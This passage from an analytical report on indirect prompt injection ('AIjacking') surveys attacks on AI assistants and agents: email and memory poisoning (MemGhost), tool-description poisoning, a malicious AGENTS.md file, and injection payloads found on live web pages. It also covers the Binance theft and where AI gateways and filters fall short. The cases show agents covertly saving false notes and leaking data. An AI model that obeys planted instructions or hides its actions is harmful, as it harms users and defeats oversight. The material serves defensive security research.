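In another experiment, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket and added a delivery address, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers got around this by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus complied without any injection, since the request came from the user's account.

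These cases came from a study that found more than 20 security issues in products from five companies. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes other results from the study, including phishing emails that Anthropic's Claude extension sent and cloud servers that Gemini in Chrome deleted. Only Google patched every flaw Zenity reported. The other companies could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of some, or did not consider them worth fixing. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year.

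The two reports differ on which browser resisted the attacks best. SC Media names Chrome with Gemini, while Gulf News reports that the researchers found the strongest protections in Atlas. Neither report includes success rates that would settle the question.

### Stored memory and tool descriptions

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web in July, presents four findings from about ten days as ways of exploiting one flaw: an attack on an agent's memory, changes in the tools that suppliers offer to assistants, a forged click in a browser extension, and poisoned examples. The findings have less in common than this grouping suggests, and only the memory attack is a demonstrated attack through text that an assistant reads while working.

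Some assistants keep notes on a user's preferences, contacts and past tasks, and load them into the context window at the start of each session. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one email could plant a false note. The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that stores its memory in text files. The attacker knows the victim's email address but cannot query the agent, see its replies or try again after sending the email.

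The attack succeeds only if the agent writes the false statement into its memory, doesn't mention this in its visible reply, and acts differently in a later session because of the statement. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test case in which the false statement raised the user's daily limit for Zelle payments to $10,000.

The team built an email generator called MemGhost by training a language model against their own copy of a personal agent. The training rewarded emails that got the agent to save the note without mentioning it in its reply. On 56 cases kept out of the training, the full attack succeeded in 49 (87.5%) with OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4%) with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and the Sonnet 4.6 model. In the OpenClaw runs behind that figure, the agent checked the inbox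 on a schedule, with no user watching. The attack generally succeeded less often when a user had asked for the check and could see the reply.

The tests also started with the email already in the inbox, so they don't show how many such emails a spam filter would stop. Emails that bluntly told the agent to save something and keep quiet about it mostly failed. An attacker would therefore need something like MemGhost to succeed, though training it requires no access to the victim.

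The assistant treats a poisoned memory as something it has learned about its user, so the harmful answer may come weeks later, in a session that contains no outside text. That makes the attack harder to trace than EchoLeak, where an investigator could in principle find the email among the messages retrieved in the conversation that leaked the data. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from Forcepoint, another security company, in which the false fact comes from hidden text on a web page instead of an email. After ZombieAgent, BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* advised companies to turn off ChatGPT's memory where their teams don't need it.

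Tool descriptions also enter the context window. Each tool's supplier writes a short text explaining what the tool does and when to use it, and the model relies on this text when choosing a tool call. An instruction hidden there would reach the model without any email or document. This technique is called tool poisoning. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) examines seven programs that use MCP, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, and notes that few studies have compared how such programs behave in practice.

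The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for about six weeks in May and June 2026 (*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*). In that time, 931 of them (37%) changed. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and by the end 283 connectors were adding their own instructions to the model's context. Users rarely received a notice or a new request for consent.

PromptArmor did not find an attack. Most suppliers used the new instructions to help the model work with their product. But the connector for a product called Aleph included an instruction to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results, and that feedback could include sensitive material from the user's work. A company that reviewed the connector only before this instruction appeared would have approved different instructions from the ones its assistant later read.

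The forged click worked on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension offers nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, and starts one when the user clicks. The security company Manifold Security found that it never checked whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake it. The attacker must first get a malicious extension onto the victim's browser. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the user must also approve the task, unless they have chosen to let Claude act without asking. According to TechRadar, Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 by default and 9.6 when Claude acts without asking. Anthropic had limited outside callers to the fixed tasks in May, but the fake click still worked in July. OffSeq reports that Anthropic acknowledged the finding and was tracking it as part of a broader issue.

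This is AIjacking without prompt injection. The attacker controls the assistant's access, but there is no malicious text for a filter to find, and the model doesn't confuse data with instructions. Browsers already mark simulated clicks as untrusted, so ordinary code could reject them.

The remaining study found that fewer than ten malicious examples could lead a model to write insecure code on new tasks while appearing to work normally, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026). This attack poisons the model, whereas the other inputs here reach an assistant through its connections.

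### The inputs compared

| Input | Product | What sets it off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a service mailbox | Copilot Studio agent | The email arrives | Customer records go to the attacker |
| Document | ChatGPT with Google Drive | User asks for a summary | API keys leak |
| Document, invitation or email | Gemini Enterprise | Employee runs a search | Company data leaks |
| Support ticket | Cursor with Jira | Cursor reads the ticket | Secrets leak from code or local files |
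| Customer case | Salesforce Einstein | Einstein processes the case | Customers' email addresses change |
| Email in a connected inbox | ChatGPT Deep Research | User asks for a report on emails | Personal data leaves from OpenAI's servers |
| Calendar invitation | Comet | User asks for help with the appointment | Local files leak |
| Web page | Atlas | User asks to sign up for a newsletter | All WhatsApp contacts get a message |
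| Email saved to memory | OpenClaw | Agent checks the inbox | False note changes later answers |
| Tool description | Claude and ChatGPT connectors | Model reads the description | No attack shown; text often changes |

Most of these attacks needed the user to make an ordinary request, and none of those requests was a mistake that training could easily prevent. As in the appliance company's case, the damage depended more on what the assistant was connected to than on the input.

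Most of the researchers who reported these attacks work for companies that sell security products. Zenity offers protection for Copilot Studio, the product it attacked. In its sales material it calls the demonstration agent "misconfigured", a narrower criticism than the one it makes of the platform in its research report. Noma sells a platform for securing AI agents, as TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* points out. Radware ends its account of ShadowLeak by inviting readers to test its product, and PromptArmor sells the monitoring that its figures support. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities and a public research institute, are an exception.

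These interests cast little doubt on the exploits, because Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all changed their products in response. They matter more when a finder claims that a problem is widespread or that one kind of product will solve it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), by practitioners who distrust overhyped security research, still called Zenity's report "sobering reading" for companies planning to introduce such agents.

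Selection bias is a more serious problem. Researchers publish the attacks that work, usually after many failed attempts, and Radware is unusual in describing its failures. Only MemGhost reports a success rate based on a stated number of cases, so a company can't use the other demonstrations, including EchoLeak, to judge which of two assistants is safer.

Vendors have also fixed many of the flaws, so a company using ChatGPT, Copilot Studio or Gemini Enterprise today would not face these attacks in the form the researchers published. The fixes range in scope from Sentry's filter for one piece of text to Perplexity's block on opening local files. Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that prompt injection was still largely a subject of academic research and that attackers rarely used it.

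## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Since Google made that statement, its researchers and several security companies have searched for injections in real use. Most of what they found is text on public web pages. Such text proves that somebody wrote an instruction for AI systems, but not that any assistant read or obeyed it. If an assistant does obey, outsiders learn of the harm only when the victim notices and reports it.

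### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages every month. Most are static, including blogs, forums and the comments on them. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people checked the results.

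Matching phrases alone would have been misleading, because most of the matches were harmless. Researchers, bloggers and security journalists quote injections to explain them. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes the same problem in a search by the security company Forcepoint. An attack and an article about it can contain identical wording, so a scanner has to check whether the author concealed the text and whether it addresses an AI system or only quotes an example. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, even opens its article on web injections with a protective instruction telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted below. A company that filters what its assistants read will have the same problem with its security team's email.

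Many of the real injections were pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that told visiting assistants to tweet like a bird. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, or assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some of the promotional text appeared to come from an automated marketing tool. Owners who wanted to keep AI agents away usually asked them not to crawl the site, but one tried to lure them to a page that streams endless text, which could waste an agent's resources or make it time out.

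Google classed two groups of pages as malicious. A small number contained instructions to steal data, such as telling an assistant to collect credentials and email them to a given address. Others told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Most of the people responsible seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, the year of EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

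The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence of a trend because Google published no counts, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands. Google also did not say whether it had corrected for snapshot size, and the difference between two and three billion pages could by itself produce a rise that large. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to cut costs. That may well be right, but a scan that ends in February 2026 can't be used to test that prediction.

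The scan also missed most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, and it could miss any injection with unfamiliar wording. The larger gap for enterprise assistants is private material, since a web archive does not include the emails, documents, invitations and tickets used in most of the demonstrated attacks. An attacker who wants one company's customer records has little reason to post the instructions publicly, so a scan of public pages will find many pranksters and very few people attacking a particular company.

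### What security companies found on live sites

Unit 42 used its own telemetry, the data that security companies collect while monitoring traffic and websites. Its strongest case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which it first reported in December 2025. The page had a fake discount, invented customer comments and hidden instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one page, and the attackers had labelled their hiding methods in the code. The hidden text served the fraud directly, so this was probably not a prank.

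The attackers in this case wanted an AI ad checker to return a false verdict, which did not require moving any data, so a control that looks for leaks would not have detected the attack. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" of AI ad review, but it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use.

Unit 42 also describes twelve other cases:

| What the planted text asked an AI system to do | Unit 42's severity rating |
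|---|---|
| Recommend a site impersonating a betting company | High |
| Delete its database | Critical |
| Sign the user up for a paid plan | High |
| Delete all files and crash the machine | Critical |
| Donate through a payment link | High |
| Buy a pair of running shoes | High |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | High |
| Hand over a company's contact data | Critical |
| Rate a job candidate as extremely qualified | Medium |
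| Produce irrelevant output | Low |
| Print "cabbage" five million times | Low |
| Write only praise for a spa | Medium |

These ratings reflect the attacker's intent, because Unit 42 had little information about which injections work. A hidden comment with an instruction to delete the AI's database is therefore rated "critical" even if no assistant with a database ever reads it. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages these shares are based on, so they show the mix of attempts but not how common the attempts are.

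In 37.8% of cases the instruction was visible on the page, often in a footer that few people read, so software that strips hidden text from web pages would miss more than a third of them. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the wording as persuasion, such as claiming special authority or presenting the request as a compliance task. Some attackers also used a script to assemble the text only after the page had loaded, which a scan of static pages like Google's could easily miss.

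Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. Sewani describes ten payloads from live sites, including one that directs an agent to a site's administration page, another that tells it to delete what looks like a backup folder, and a third that sends it to a donation link. Forcepoint and Unit 42 both report the instruction to pay $5,000 through PayPal on the same website, so adding up the companies' cases would count some of them twice.

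Sewani considers that PayPal instruction ready to use in an attack because it specifies the amount, the link and the buttons to press. Other examples are less clearly criminal. One tells the assistant to send a secret API key but also not to reveal "the flag", the term for what players look for in hacking competitions. Another cites copyright in forbidding the assistant to discuss the page, and suggests a poem about corn instead. A third tells the assistant to credit the site's author and use the word "cows" repeatedly.

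The same template appeared on several sites, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tooling. It may be, but people also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another, which would produce the same pattern in a scan. Sewani also writes that every case ends with "a real-world action", but the evidence is limited to the pages themselves and does not show any assistant carrying out an instruction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such pages, and both make headline claims that their cases do not fully support.

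### Attempts that reach an assistant

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that models reading these pages showed limited compliance with the injected instructions, reaching 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the input kept the page's structure, which gives a model clues about what each piece of text is. The risk therefore depends partly on how a company's software converts web pages before passing them to the model.

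An 8% success rate is useful to an attacker who can leave an instruction online and wait for thousands of visits. It is also a poor guide to how often a carefully built attack would succeed. The MemGhost emails, refined through training against an agent, succeeded far more often. Most people who planted instructions in web pages had probably not tested them first.

A case from October 2026 came closer to harm. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security company Forever Security found a malicious file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which let anyone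 who has them use an account without logging in.

Forever Security reported that it saw the attack in progress and stopped it before it did any meaningful damage. TechRadar's account doesn't specify which steps the agent had already taken. The researchers then reproduced the attack with two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers could not find out how the file had arrived, but they suspect a compromised website, since a site can make a browser save certain files to the Downloads folder without a click.

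An AGENTS.md file is supposed to contain instructions, and the agent is supposed to follow them, so this attack doesn't depend on the agent mistaking data for an instruction. The mistake is to trust a file because of its name when a stranger can put it there. For this reason, the researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to patch. They advise users not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, to keep approval prompts and sandboxes switched on, and to check the agent's settings for a proxy they did not set up, through which an attacker could read the agent's traffic.

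The malicious package was about two years old and came from an earlier, unrelated campaign. Whoever wrote the file only had to add a new way to deliver existing malware, which is far less work than building EchoLeak. However, the case comes from a single report by a security vendor about one customer, and the attacker is unknown.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. They used one of Binance's internal AI tools during the attack. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) calls it the biggest crypto theft on record, above the $1.5 billion taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November.

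The attack began in June. An engineer on the team that develops and runs Binance's wallets wanted to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. The attackers had placed it in an advertisement so that it ranked above the real one in a search engine, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance's security team noticed and replaced the engineer's computer and credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else worked on the wallets.

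In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through a legitimate job site. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) reports that, in a video interview, the supposed recruiter shared social media accounts containing personal photos and videos to gain the engineer's trust. After a second interview, with the "chief executive" of the invented company, the engineer downloaded a programming assignment to a work computer, and setting it up ran malicious code. According to Binance's statement, quoted in ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, the malware replaced part of a genuine development tool, and the company's security software did not detect it.

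On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. Both engineers worked on the wallets, and one was the engineer from June. On one device, the attackers found a credential for deploying containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems, as The Block (2026) and Mynavi News report. Nine days later, they deployed a container and ran a script that gave them access to the internal service that signs wallet transactions.

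Within four minutes, the attackers had moved about 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five of Binance's internet-connected wallets. They also took about 18,270 bitcoins and large amounts of other currencies, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026).

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the transfers continued. The attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum network to give themselves delegated rights over Binance's wallets. Those rights existed on the blockchain, where the exchange's withdrawal system could not block them. According to Mynavi News, Binance could not cancel them quickly because it splits control of its wallet keys among several parties, so no single key was enough. The company had to devise a new procedure, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

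Binance reported that it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and promised to bear the losses itself. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group backed by the North Korean state. North Korea rejects the accusation.

### Was the Binance theft a case of AIjacking?

The attackers used a company's AI tool to cause confirmed harm on a very large scale. Mynavi News points out that the initial report does not disclose which function of the tool they abused. Binance refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling".

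Some press accounts make stronger claims. ITPro writes that the attackers took advantage of "a flaw" in the tool, but the Binance statements it quotes don't describe one. The National reports that the tool gave the attackers control of the two engineers' wallets, while The Block and iTnews report control of the engineers' devices. A tool that could give attackers control of wallets would have been much more dangerous than one that led to two computers. The report of device control fits better with the later steps, in which the attackers still needed a deployment credential and nine days.

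Several explanations fit what Binance has published. The tool may have had rights over colleagues' computers, and the attackers may have asked it to use them. They may have planted instructions in material that the tool later read while working for those colleagues, which would be indirect prompt injection. Or they may have altered the tool's software so that it delivered malware to other users. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would be sensible in any of these cases. Prompt injection is possible, but no published evidence establishes it.

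The right defence depends on which explanation is correct. A filter for planted instructions could have helped only if the attackers planted some. If they typed requests from a real employee's account, Binance would have needed to limit what the tool could do to other people's devices. If they changed the tool's code, they did not need to influence a model, and Binance would have needed to protect the server and its updates.

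If AIjacking means an outsider's control over an assistant's access and tools, the theft probably qualifies, because the attackers were outsiders and the tool helped them reach devices they did not yet control. However, "AI tool" is a vague description, and if the attackers used the tool's server only to distribute malware, the term AIjacking would add nothing. NIST's narrower definition of agent hijacking requires indirect prompt injection, so the theft falls outside it on the evidence so far. Security teams can use Bargury's term to include cases like this one early, but any count of AIjackings then depends on facts that victims may never release.

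In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, said the case was new because the attackers used the victim's AI. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". Segal called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with the AI tools a company uses.

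Segal relied on the public record, but the reading fits it. The reading is also a reason to be cautious about attributing the whole $6.3 billion to AIjacking. The attackers used the AI tool to get onto two more computers, then used the deployment permission to reach the wallets. They already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the others some other way. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction, and argued for separating assets. Segal advised running unvetted code only on a disposable virtual machine, which would have blocked the fake assignment before any AI tool was involved.

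### How often attackers target assistants

Estimating a company's risk requires knowing how many assistants come under attack in a year and how many of those attacks succeed. Web scans count pages, and the Binance theft is a single incident, so neither provides these figures.

*OllamaDrama* (2026) reports on four honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. They imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, and were open to the internet without a password. In 84 days they recorded 290,887 interactions, or roughly 870 per decoy per day, from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated probes to find out what was running. Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, extract information about the system, inject prompts or get the model to use tools.

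Attackers therefore look for exposed AI systems constantly, but these decoys resemble an unlocked server more than Microsoft 365 Copilot. Anyone who finds such a server can send it requests directly, whereas an outsider usually has to reach an enterprise assistant through something it reads. A comparable study of assistants would need decoy mailboxes and shared folders with an assistant working on them, and it would still mainly catch attackers who choose their victims at random. A decoy would not have interested the Binance attackers, who spent months learning who worked on the wallets.

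The Czech site Lupa.cz reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used database of attackers' techniques, added an entry called "AI-Enabled Exfiltration" in 2026. The entry describes an attacker who plants an instruction in content that an AI agent processes, so that the agent uses its own connections to send data out of the company. Having a common name for this attack should make incidents easier to compare, but the entry includes no data on how often it happens.

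Some attacks are also easier to detect than others. Binance was almost certain to notice $6.3 billion leaving its wallets, but a company that lost files to an attack like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak might never notice. The provider would often have the best evidence, but it has a commercial interest in how the public sees its product.

Employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that someone who ran malicious code during a job interview can't report it without admitting that they used a company laptop to look for another job. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who make such reports. Until they do, Segal expects companies to learn of these incidents late and incompletely.

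## How a gateway works, and the arguments from its design

An AI gateway is a proxy between a company's assistants and the models and tools they use. It can record what the assistants read and did, and it can block a message before it is delivered. A company needs its own record if it wants to learn of a hijacking without waiting for its AI provider or an employee to report it.

### One email through the gateway

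The appliance company's developers would connect their support assistant to a gateway by changing the address its software sends model calls to. The sample program in TrueFoundry's *Prompt Injection Defense at the Gateway* uses the gateway's address and a gateway key in place of the model provider's. TrueFoundry sells the gateway it describes.

Suppose the stranger's email arrives, with its hidden request for other customers' details. The assistant's software puts the email below the system instructions, as before, and sends everything to the gateway. The gateway checks the key, which identifies the assistant and determines which models it may use and how much it may spend. The gateway then runs a classifier that scores the text for signs of injection, and other checks that look for things like card numbers or passwords. If the text passes, the gateway converts the request into the provider's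 format and forwards it to the model.

The model replies with a tool call to query the customer database, and the gateway inspects this reply too. If the company also routes its tools through the gateway, the gateway checks the call against the company's rules before the query runs and blocks any call that breaks them. When the records come back, the gateway can scan them for planted text before the model reads them. The software then sends the records to the model in a second call, and the same checks apply until the assistant sends its answer.

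Palo Alto Networks' *What Is an AI Gateway?* describes the model's part of this path in six steps. The last is a log entry that records the user or team, the cost, the delay and which checks fired.

At each checkpoint, the gateway can let the message through, redact part of it, block it or hold it for human review. For suspected injections, TrueFoundry prefers to block clear cases and send doubtful ones to review, because redaction may miss part of the attack and leave a compromised request that looks clean. TrueFoundry leaves the application's developers to decide which actions, such as refunds, always need a person's approval.

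A gateway can also pass a message on with a warning. Portkey's *Securing enterprise AI with gateways and guardrails* proposes two new status codes, the numbers a server returns to report how a request went. Code 446 would mean that a check blocked the request, and 246 that the request succeeded although a check had failed. With a 246, the application still receives the answer, so the warning protects users only if the developers have written code that acts on it.

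How well a check protects an assistant also depends on its settings. TrueFoundry's gateway can run a check in an audit mode, which only logs violations, or in an enforcing mode, which blocks them. A middle setting blocks violations but lets traffic through if the checking service fails. TrueFoundry recommends this setting for most production use because an outage at the checking service would otherwise stop a customer's assistants. The assistants then run without the check until the service recovers.

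TrueFoundry warns that the most common gap is scanning only what the user types and ignoring documents and tool results. Yet its own sample program applies the injection detector only to the model's input and filters tool results for personal data. The input check could still catch an instruction in a tool result on the next model call if it reads the whole context and not just the latest message, which a customer would have to find out.

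### Products with similar names

Vendors use "gateway" for several kinds of product, and some products that do a similar job have other names. These products differ in which traffic they can inspect.

| Control | What it inspects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway (or LLM gateway) | Prompts and replies between the company's applications and models | What an application does after it receives a reply |
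| MCP or tool gateway | Tool calls and their results | The model calls that led to them |
| AI usage control | Employees' conversations with outside chatbots | What the chatbot does on its provider's servers |
| Checks built into the assistant | Steps at which the platform offers a control point | Steps without a control point |

An MCP gateway on its own receives the least information about a hijacking. In the appliance company's case, it would receive a well-formed database query from an assistant with permission to make it, but not the email that prompted the query. A model gateway would receive the email and also the query, because the model writes its tool calls into its replies, but it could not confirm what the application then did. Palo Alto Networks uses "AI gateway" for a product that combines both kinds and adds controls on how agents behave over several steps.

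According to the security company Akamai, Gartner uses the term "AI usage control" for tools that manage employees' use of third-party AI. One example is a web proxy that monitors what staff paste into a public chatbot. Portkey makes the same distinction between two Palo Alto Networks products, saying that Prisma AIRS protects applications and agents that a company builds, while AI Access covers employees' use of other companies' AI tools. A company that bought only Prisma AIRS would have little control over its employees' ChatGPT accounts.

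Built-in checks run inside the software that operates the assistant, so they don't depend on network traffic. The Agent Control Standard, which Bargury helped create, defines "hooks", points at which the platform pauses so that a policy program can allow, deny or modify the next step. These points include receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory and running code, according to Business Wire. A hook on stored memories would cover attacks like MemGhost, in which the agent saves a false note to its own files. A tool gateway would probably miss that step because the agent doesn't need to call an outside tool to write the note.

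The standard's creators donated it to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, as OWASP (2026) announced in September. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same abbreviation and a similar purpose. Either specification helps a customer only if the assistant's maker builds in the hooks.

There is little good data on how many companies run an AI gateway. Palo Alto Networks' *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the company's gateway processed more than 68 trillion tokens in a month, which could come from many customers or a few large ones. It also reports, using data from the company's firewalls, that "MCP activity" rose from 11% to 41.4% between late 2025 and mid-2026, but does not explain what these are percentages of. Akamai cites a Gartner forecast that more than half of enterprises will use dedicated AI usage control by 2030,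 but that is a different product from a gateway.

### The vendors' case

The main arguments for gateways come from companies that sell them. Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey in 2026 and built Portkey's technology into its own gateway, so the two now share an interest. TrueFoundry sells its own gateway, though it also offers Palo Alto Networks' checks as an add-on.

The central argument for a gateway is that it lets a company enforce its rules in one place. Palo Alto Networks describes twenty teams that each build their own logging, cost controls and connections to model providers. TrueFoundry argues that separate security checks become inconsistent over time and leave gaps. In Portkey's account of a joint webinar, Spencer Thellmann, a product manager at Palo Alto Networks, says that once a company sets up checks at the gateway, they apply to every connected application.

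This is a sound argument about coverage, because a company with a hundred assistants is unlikely to configure a hundred filters equally well. But central enforcement doesn't make a filter better at recognising an attack, and an attacker who finds wording that gets past the filter can try it on every assistant behind the gateway.

Vendors also value the gateway's independence from the model, because a company can change its model provider and keep the same rules. The gateway also works outside the assistant, so an instruction that takes over the assistant's model doesn't switch off the gateway's checks. This independence holds for a fixed rule, such as a ban on a particular tool. It is weaker for a filter, because filters usually rely on another AI model to read the same text, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out. That second model can misjudge a malicious email even if it doesn't follow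 the email's instructions. TrueFoundry's built-in injection check, for example, uses Microsoft's Prompt Shields, the same type of classifier that the EchoLeak email got past.

Gateways also let a company replace the model provider's keys with scoped credentials, which work only for a particular user or team and within set limits. Developers no longer need copies of a powerful key, and the company can cancel one credential without affecting the others. Scoped credentials protect well against LLMjacking, the theft of access to models, but less well against AIjacking, because a hijacked assistant uses its own valid credential. In that case, the benefit depends on how narrowly the company has limited the assistant's permissions.

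Some people who don't sell gateways also support the argument for central logs. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to record enough to spot suspicious activity, which could include the model's full inputs and outputs and its tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning.

That warning is most likely when the attacker can practise only on the victim's assistant. A stranger trying to hijack the appliance company's custom-built assistant has to send it emails, and each failed attempt could leave a trace. But the MemGhost team trained its email generator on its own copy of a personal agent, and anyone can buy access to a popular commercial assistant and practise on that. After such practice, the victim's log would show only the attack that worked.

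Logs would still help investigators after an attack. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording each tool call's name and arguments, the identity behind it, whether a person approved it, and an identifier that links the steps of one task. It also recommends storing the logs where the agent cannot alter them. The appliance company could then trace a leaked record back to the stranger's email. But the logs would also contain a lot of sensitive text, which gives attackers a reason to target the gateway.

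The remaining argument is that a gateway lets a company respond quickly to new attacks. According to Palo Alto Networks, administrators can send a new policy to all of the company's agents at once, without reinstalling any of them. When researchers publish an attack, the company could disable the affected tool that day instead of waiting for each team to change its application. The slow repair of EchoLeak suggests that a quick temporary measure would be valuable, though only for assistants whose traffic passes through the gateway. A rule that disables the tool would also stay effective longer than one that blocks the attack's published wording, and David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases.

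None of these vendors' articles reports what share of attacks a gateway stopped. In the demonstration Portkey describes, the system blocked credit card data and unsafe web addresses, which are easier to recognise than an instruction written like an ordinary business email. Portkey also calls the layers that detect injections "deterministic". A scan can be deterministic in that it runs on every message, but its classification of a disguised instruction is still an estimate.

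TrueFoundry more candidly tells readers to avoid any claim that a product "blocks all prompt injection", and it considers limiting an assistant's access more robust than detecting attacks. In its launch announcement, Palo Alto Networks promises to stop data from leaving the company while "neutralizing prompt injection attempts", but it gives no test results to support this.

### What a gateway can and cannot judge

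The case against gateways starts from the weakness that makes AIjacking possible, which is that a language model mixes everything it reads. A gateway can record that an email entered the model's context window and that a database query followed, but it can't determine whether the email caused the query. Security engineers use a data flow graph to trace how an input affects an ordinary program. In Zenity Labs' *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, Bargury explains that nobody can draw one for a language model. An observer can't tell which part of a document ended up in a search or prompted it.

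Even if the gateway could trace a lookup to an outsider's email, that would not show the appliance company whether the lookup was an attack. The assistant exists to act on customers' requests, so an outsider's email causes every legitimate lookup too. The gateway would have to decide whether this customer should get these records.

To do that, the gateway needs the sender's identity and a record of which orders belong to the sender. The identity is in the company's mail system, and the order records are in its database. A gateway that receives only text and a tool call has no reliable source for either unless the developers include both with each request. If they do, the gateway can apply a simple rule without assessing the email's wording.

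Some attacks consist of steps that are harmless on their own. The support assistant is allowed to look up a customer and send an email, but it does damage if it emails one person's data to another. Wise, in *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, argues that a rule that checks one action at a time misses such attacks. Wise writes for Zenity, which sells checks on agents' actions as an alternative to filtering at the edge of the network, so this criticism also comes from a seller. It applies to a gateway that treats each message separately, but a gateway that links all the messages of one task could compare the steps.

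Inspection also takes time, and vendors' ways of hiding the delay have drawbacks. TrueFoundry runs the input check while the model is already working and cancels the model call if the check fails, which adds little delay to a clean request. Replies are harder to check because many assistants stream them, showing each word as the model produces it. TrueFoundry's gateway doesn't apply its output checks to streamed answers because there is no complete text to examine, so a company that turns on streaming loses the check that might detect customer data in an outgoing image address. Palo Alto Networks advertises a delay of less than a millisecond, but that figure is for routing a request, not inspecting it.

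A strict filter will also block some legitimate messages that contain instructions, and TrueFoundry expects employees to look for ways around the filter when that happens. For example, an email saying "please cancel my order and send the refund to my new account" contains instructions that could come from an honest customer or a thief.

### Three assistants and a customer's gateway

A gateway can act only on traffic that reaches it. Palo Alto Networks writes of its gateway that "every AI operation flows through it", and lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among the systems that it says require one. How much of a real attack would have passed through a customer's gateway?

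In EchoLeak, a gateway would have received nothing that the model read or wrote, because both the mailbox and Copilot were on Microsoft's servers. The appliance company could route its assistant's model calls through a gateway because its own developers choose where those calls go, a choice Copilot customers don't have.

A different product, a web proxy that decrypts employees' traffic, might have caught part of the attack. It could have seen the question to Copilot, the answer and the browser's request for the image. But that request went to a Teams address, and the company's employees probably contact Teams all day, so the proxy would have had to detect company data inside an address on an approved domain. It could not have seen the last step, in which a Microsoft server sent the data to the attacker.

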